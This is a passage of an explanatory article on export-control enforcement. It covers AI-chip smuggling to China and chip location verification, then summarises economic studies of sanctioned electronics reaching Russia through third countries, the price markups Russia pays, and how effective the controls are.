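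Investigators have used all of these traces. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce relied on Nvidia's records, the site inspection and its own monitoring of chip sales. Shipping papers were important in Texas, where prosecutors say workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, and described the chips as ordinary computer parts. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in some server shipments.

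Informants have also helped. Acting on an anonymous tip, Singapore's police charged three men with fraud in February 2025. They accused the men of lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million.

Inspections can fail if suspects know what the inspectors will check. According to the New York indictment, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. They allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number labels on real servers, then put the labels on the dummies. An inspector who read only the labels would have found nothing wrong. Switching on a sample of the machines would have exposed the fraud, but that takes more time and expertise.

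The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to enforce export controls. In 2025 CNAS found that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries in the November rule. Its entire 2024 budget was about $191 million, while Megaspeed alone is thought to have acquired $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. The new rule will also give the bureau many more licence applications to review.

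### Chips that report where they are

Some American lawmakers want to automate part of the inspectors' work. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In late November it was among several export-control bills on track to be included in the year-end defence bill.

A chip doesn't need a satellite receiver for this. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away it can be:

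$$d_{\max}=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here $t$ is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

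A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The method could still fail if someone extracts a chip's key and uses it elsewhere, or if the chip never connects to the internet. If a chip stops answering, inspectors won't know where it has gone, but they will have a reason to visit its last known address. A short list of chips that have stopped answering would be far more useful to the one officer covering Southeast Asia than a long list of data centres.

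Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that works in a similar way, but customers could choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not. Location checks also don't reveal who is renting the chips. A server in Kuala Lumpur would pass every check while engineers in Hangzhou used it to train a model, and officials would need the data centre's customer records to find out.

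## Western electronics reaching Russia under sanctions

Economists have measured the flow of restricted electronics to Russia much more thoroughly than the smuggling of AI chips into China. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies restricted exports of thousands of products, most of them within weeks. Customs offices elsewhere kept recording who sold what to whom. Traders found new routes within months, but those routes did not replace all of the lost trade, and the goods became more expensive.

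### The shared list of battlefield goods

The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom share a list of the goods that Russia most wants for its weapons. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published the first version, with 38 items, in July 2023. By February 2024, the bureau's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) had grown to 50. Each item is a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, which customs offices around the world use to classify goods. A freight company in Dubai can therefore check the code on the shipping papers against the list without any technical knowledge of weapons.

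The top tier consists of integrated circuits, the chips that Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and doesn't produce itself. Lower tiers cover wireless and satellite-navigation equipment, simpler electronic components, cameras, bearings, optical parts, machines for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

The customs codes on the list are so broad that one covers processors and controllers in general, and trade figures therefore don't distinguish a chip for a missile from a chip for a washing machine. The list also covers far fewer codes than the sanctions do. By December 2022, the EU had wholly or partly restricted 2,182 codes. Studies that seem to disagree are sometimes counting different goods.

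### How trade records reveal diversion

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers rely on the exports to Russia that other countries report, or on Russian customs records obtained through unofficial channels. Those records have been less complete since 2023.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the EU sells €10 million of navigation receivers a year to a small country next to Russia, and then bans their sale to Russia. A year later, it is selling the neighbour €30 million of them. Some of the increase may have ordinary causes. The neighbour's economy is growing, and its purchases of unrestricted EU goods have risen by 50 percent. EU exports of receivers to the rest of the world have risen by 20 percent, while exports of unrestricted goods there have stayed level. Without diversion to Russia, the neighbour should be buying about €10 million × 1.5 × 1.2 = €18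 million of receivers, so these trends don't explain the other €12 million.

Economists make this comparison for thousands of products at once, using logarithms:

$$\beta=\left(\Delta\ln X_{s,n}-\Delta\ln X_{u,n}\right)-\left(\Delta\ln X_{s,w}-\Delta\ln X_{u,w}\right)$$

$X$ is the value of exports and $\Delta\ln X$ is the change in its logarithm. $s$ and $u$ stand for sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, $n$ for the neighbour and $w$ for the rest of the world. In the example, $\beta$ is about 1.10 − 0.41 − 0.18 = 0.51, so exports are 67 percent higher than expected. If direct sales of receivers to Russia fell from €200 million to €40 million, the unexplained €12 million would replace 7.5 percent of the lost sales.

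Another method compares the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade. The importer's figure is normally slightly higher because it includes freight and insurance. But the EU reports sending €30 million of receivers to the neighbour, and the neighbour reports receiving only €24 million. The lorries had to cross Russia to get there, so the missing €6 million of receivers may have stayed in Russia.

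Both methods can mislead. A Kazakh shop that used to buy German printers from a distributor in Moscow may now order them directly from Germany, which looks like diversion in the export figures. Higher prices can raise the value of trade even when the quantity of goods does not rise. Records can also disagree because a shipment left in December and arrived in January, or because two customs offices gave it different codes. Researchers therefore compare annual totals, check that the records agreed before the war, and check whether the same gap appears in trade that has no reason to cross Russia.

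Neither method works well for large trading hubs. Turkey, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy so much from Western countries for ordinary reasons that goods resold to Russia don't stand out. Official figures also omit smuggled goods.

### How much trade found another route

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) used both methods on data from January 2017 to December 2023 for exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. After the sanctions began, exports of sanctioned dual-use, industrial and luxury goods to the three countries rose 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods.

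Roughly half of the suspicious trade seems never to have reached the country named in the paperwork. For one group of engine parts, importers' records covered 95 percent of reported exports in 2021 but only 17 percent in 2022. The same test on EU trade with India, which doesn't need to cross Russia, showed no significant increase in missing goods. The Moscow distributor's case doesn't explain the missing goods, because the printers would have reached the Kazakh shop.

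The total was still small, about 10 percent of the lost direct sales to Russia, but the share was much larger for a few products. Exports of portable computers to the three countries rose by more than direct exports of them to Russia fell.

A companion study, *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), found more rerouting because it used Russian customs records of individual shipments, which include the trademark. Before the war, an Irish trading company might have sold Russia an American brand of phone made in China. Afterwards, a trader in Hong Kong might sell the same phone. The phone never passes through Europe, so European export figures don't show the change.

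By 2023, sales of Western brands through traders in countries that had not imposed sanctions had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in industrial and dual-use goods. Russian buyers replaced another 23 percent of the lost trade in dual-use goods, and 39 percent in industrial goods, by switching to other brands. The records behind these figures mostly leave out goods that enter through the customs union, so the two studies' estimates largely cover different trade.

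*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Russia's imports of restricted goods from the countries that had banned their sale fell by 55 percent through 2023. Total imports of those goods fell by only 27 percent, so other suppliers made up about half of the loss. Russian customs records list both where goods were made and where they were shipped from, and about two-thirds of the increase in imports from countries friendly to Russia was goods made in countries that had banned their sale.

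*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) reached a different conclusion from annual data for 2019 to 2024. The embargo cut EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93 percent, but Ito found only limited evidence that EU goods were reaching Russia through other countries. It seemed more common for China, India and Turkey to sell Russia comparable products. Ito looked for rerouting by linking each country's imports of a product from the EU to its exports of the same product to Russia. These figures can't show whether the goods sold to Russia came from the EU, and the analysis did not focus on Hong Kong or the UAE. Egorov and colleagues could see where the goods were made, which is better evidence, although their data end a year earlier.

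### The dispute over total imports

Estimates for the 50 listed items disagree even more. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, regularly tracks Russia's imports of them. The April edition of its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of these imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period. An earlier KSE Institute report (2024) put imports in the first ten months of 2023 only 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level.

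Much of the difference probably comes from the data. The new tracker relies on exporting countries' reports, which by its own account miss a meaningful amount of trade. China and Hong Kong are important sources of the discrepancy. Some countries have a reason to hide their sales, because the United States might punish them. The real fall may therefore be smaller than half.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a brief from the French research centre CEPII, found that by 2023 suppliers in countries without sanctions had fully replaced Russia's lost imports of 73 percent of the listed products. The figure gives every product equal weight, so a cheap bearing counts as much as an expensive processor. Russia could therefore replace most of the listed products and still be short of the ones it needs most.

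### Where the goods come from now

Before the war, China supplied 25 to 30 percent of Russia's imports of listed goods. Its share is now around 75 to 85 percent, according to the July edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). In 2025, China accounted for 95 percent of reported exports to Russia of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another.

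Russia used to buy most of its chips from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Dutch sales jumped to $63 million that December, which suggests that Russian buyers were stockpiling before the invasion. Hong Kong has since become the main source, but its sales barely match what the Netherlands alone used to supply. Hong Kong is a centre for reselling electronics, so many of these chips are probably still Western designs.

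Russia had less trouble with bearings and optical parts, which it began buying from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Machine tools are the only group on the list whose imports have grown.

Turkey and the UAE matter more as bases for traders than as manufacturers. *Decision to leave* found that they, along with China, Hong Kong and Serbia, handled the largest volumes of rerouted Western brands. The UAE doesn't publish detailed trade figures, but an earlier KSE investigation estimated that the country supplied about 5 percent of Russia's listed goods in 2023.

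### What Russia pays

Every major study finds that Russia pays extra, but estimates of the markup range from less than 50 percent to about 300 percent. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports a finding by the Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT) that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods shipped to Russia rose 87 percent from 2021 to 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sent elsewhere.

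| Study | Goods and period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision to leave* | Western brands, to the end of 2023 | Other brands of the same product | Extra rise of about 25% |
| BOFIT, reported by The Moscow Times | Export-controlled goods from China, 2021 to 2024 | Similar Chinese goods sent elsewhere | Rise of 87%, against 9% |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | High-priority goods, after February 2022 | The same goods sold to other countries | Rise of 122% |
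| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods from China, 2025 | China's prices for other customers | Premium of about 300% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods from all suppliers, most of the war | World prices | Premium below 50% |

The last two results come from the same study and can both be right. Suppose China sells a bearing for $10 to most customers and $40 to Russia, while the average world price is $30. Russia then pays 300 percent more than China's other customers, but only 33 percent more than the world price. Russia also gets some goods from other suppliers at little or no premium.

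The 300 percent figure doesn't show that sanctions quadrupled prices. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it bought better products. After 2022 it may also have moved to the more expensive end of China's range to replace German or Japanese equipment, and some of what China ships may even be German or Japanese. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that imports of Western-made metalworking machines had increased, although total imports of Western industrial equipment had fallen 23 percent by value. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on the method, and that Russia's overall premium seems to have fallen recently.

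Higher prices can hide a drop in supply, making export controls look useless if only the dollar value of trade is counted. Fortune (2025), citing Bank of Finland research, reported that China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76 percent in value between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 percent, which means Russia was paying about twice as much for each bearing.

Emlinger and Lefebvre concluded that Russia paid more mainly because suppliers raised their profit margins once their Western competitors had left. Freight and insurance added an average of 3 percent to import prices, and 53 percent for high-priority goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Russia had generally switched to cheaper countries of origin, so the switch could not explain the increase.

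### How quickly traders adapted

New routes through the Caucasus and Central Asia appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. Independent traders elsewhere responded about as quickly. Their share of Western-branded sales began to rise in April 2022 and levelled off in mid-2023, about 40 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

Before the war, a single distributor often handled most of Russia's imports of a given branded product. Many newly formed importers then entered the market, so the business did not depend on a few firms. By the end of 2023, 69 percent of importing firms had bought Western brands through a combination of product, brand and exporting country that was absent from pre-sanctions records.

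The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it put more than 200 companies outside Russia on the Entity List for diverting goods there, but the owner of a listed company can register another one, sometimes at the same address. This makes it hard to stop the trade by naming companies. In June 2024 the bureau began listing addresses too, starting with eight in Hong Kong, according to BakerHostetler (2024). It added three in China and one in Turkey in August. A new company at one of these addresses faces the same licence requirement as the old one.

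It is unclear how long a listed trader's customers take to find a replacement, because the main studies track products and routes rather than individual firms. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a modelling study in the Bank of Finland's collection, found that extending export bans to selected foreign intermediaries reduced Russia's imports of critical technology. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that listing intermediaries can be useful even if the trade eventually resumes.

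### Pressure on transit routes and banks

In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Over the rest of the year, the amount of these goods that went missing on the way to Central Asia and the Caucasus fell compared with other products, though some still went missing. Other restricted goods that the ban did not yet cover showed no similar decline.

Banks are another point of control. An exporter that doesn't trust a distant buyer may ask for a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the goods have shipped. The buyer's bank and the exporter's bank both check the customers. *Lost in transit* found much less rerouting of products that usually depend on such letters. This suggests that bank checks deter diversion, although those products may differ in other ways.

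On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which exposed foreign banks to sanctions for certain dealings with Russia's military industry (Debevoise, *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions*, 2024). A bank in Mumbai cut off from the dollar system would lose far more than it could earn from a few shipments of components.

India is the clearest example of how the threat of sanctions can reduce sales to Russia. In an average month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of simple electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras from India. Monthly sales rose to $69 million in June 2024. In July, the US deputy Treasury secretary reportedly sent a warning letter to the Indian Banks' Association. Sales still reached $137 million in August, perhaps because buyers had already placed their orders, then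 dropped to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop to the threat of sanctions, but add that Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade.

Malaysia's sales of bearings and similar parts peaked the same August, at $20 million, and stayed below $1 million a month for most of 2025. The cause of the decline is less clear. The United States also issued warnings in Central Asia, but bne IntelliNews cites a report that Russia received more of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan in 2025.

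The effect on China is also uncertain. If the December 2023 order had suddenly made payment much riskier, the premium that Russia pays there might have jumped, but it did not. However, prices cover only completed sales, so they don't show how many orders fell through because a bank refused the payment.

### Whether the controls are working

Kuzio argues in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* that the controls have failed to stop Russia's arms industry from expanding. Ukrainian investigators keep finding Western parts in Russian weapons, including American and European components made in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones*. These finds prove that restricted parts still reach Russia, but they don't show how many others Russia wanted and could not get.

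Egorov and colleagues provide the best evidence of harm to Russia's economy. They compared Russian firms that had imported the restricted goods before the war with similar firms that had not. Sales at the importing firms fell by 14 percent, and by about 20 percent in science and technology. The losses were as large in 2023 as in 2022, so finding new suppliers had not solved the problem. Firms that had military-related contracts suffered too.

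The higher prices are also a burden on Russia. Western brands made up about 35 percent of its imports in 2023. If all of them carried a 25 percent mark-up, about $7 of every $100 Russia spent on imports would go to the mark-up. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) take such increases as strong evidence that sanctions have limited Russia's access to these goods. But wartime demand probably explains part of the rise, since arms factories would have bought more chips and bearings even without sanctions.

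The evidence therefore favours the view that the controls work by making goods scarcer and more expensive for the economy as a whole, but it is weaker for weapons. A missile factory needs far fewer chips than a car industry, and the government can give it first choice of whatever arrives. A 27 percent fall in imports could close civilian production lines without reducing missile production. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) concludes that sanctions have raised Russia's costs but are not enough on their own, and that Ukraine still needs money and equipment.

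Russia may also be using worse parts. Its Shahed attack drones now contain Chinese and Taiwanese components in place of some Dutch ones. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, has said cautiously that Iskander ballistic missiles have become significantly less accurate. Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctions work, and poor components are only one possible cause. But if they did make the missiles less accurate, sanctions would have had a military effect that import figures cannot show.
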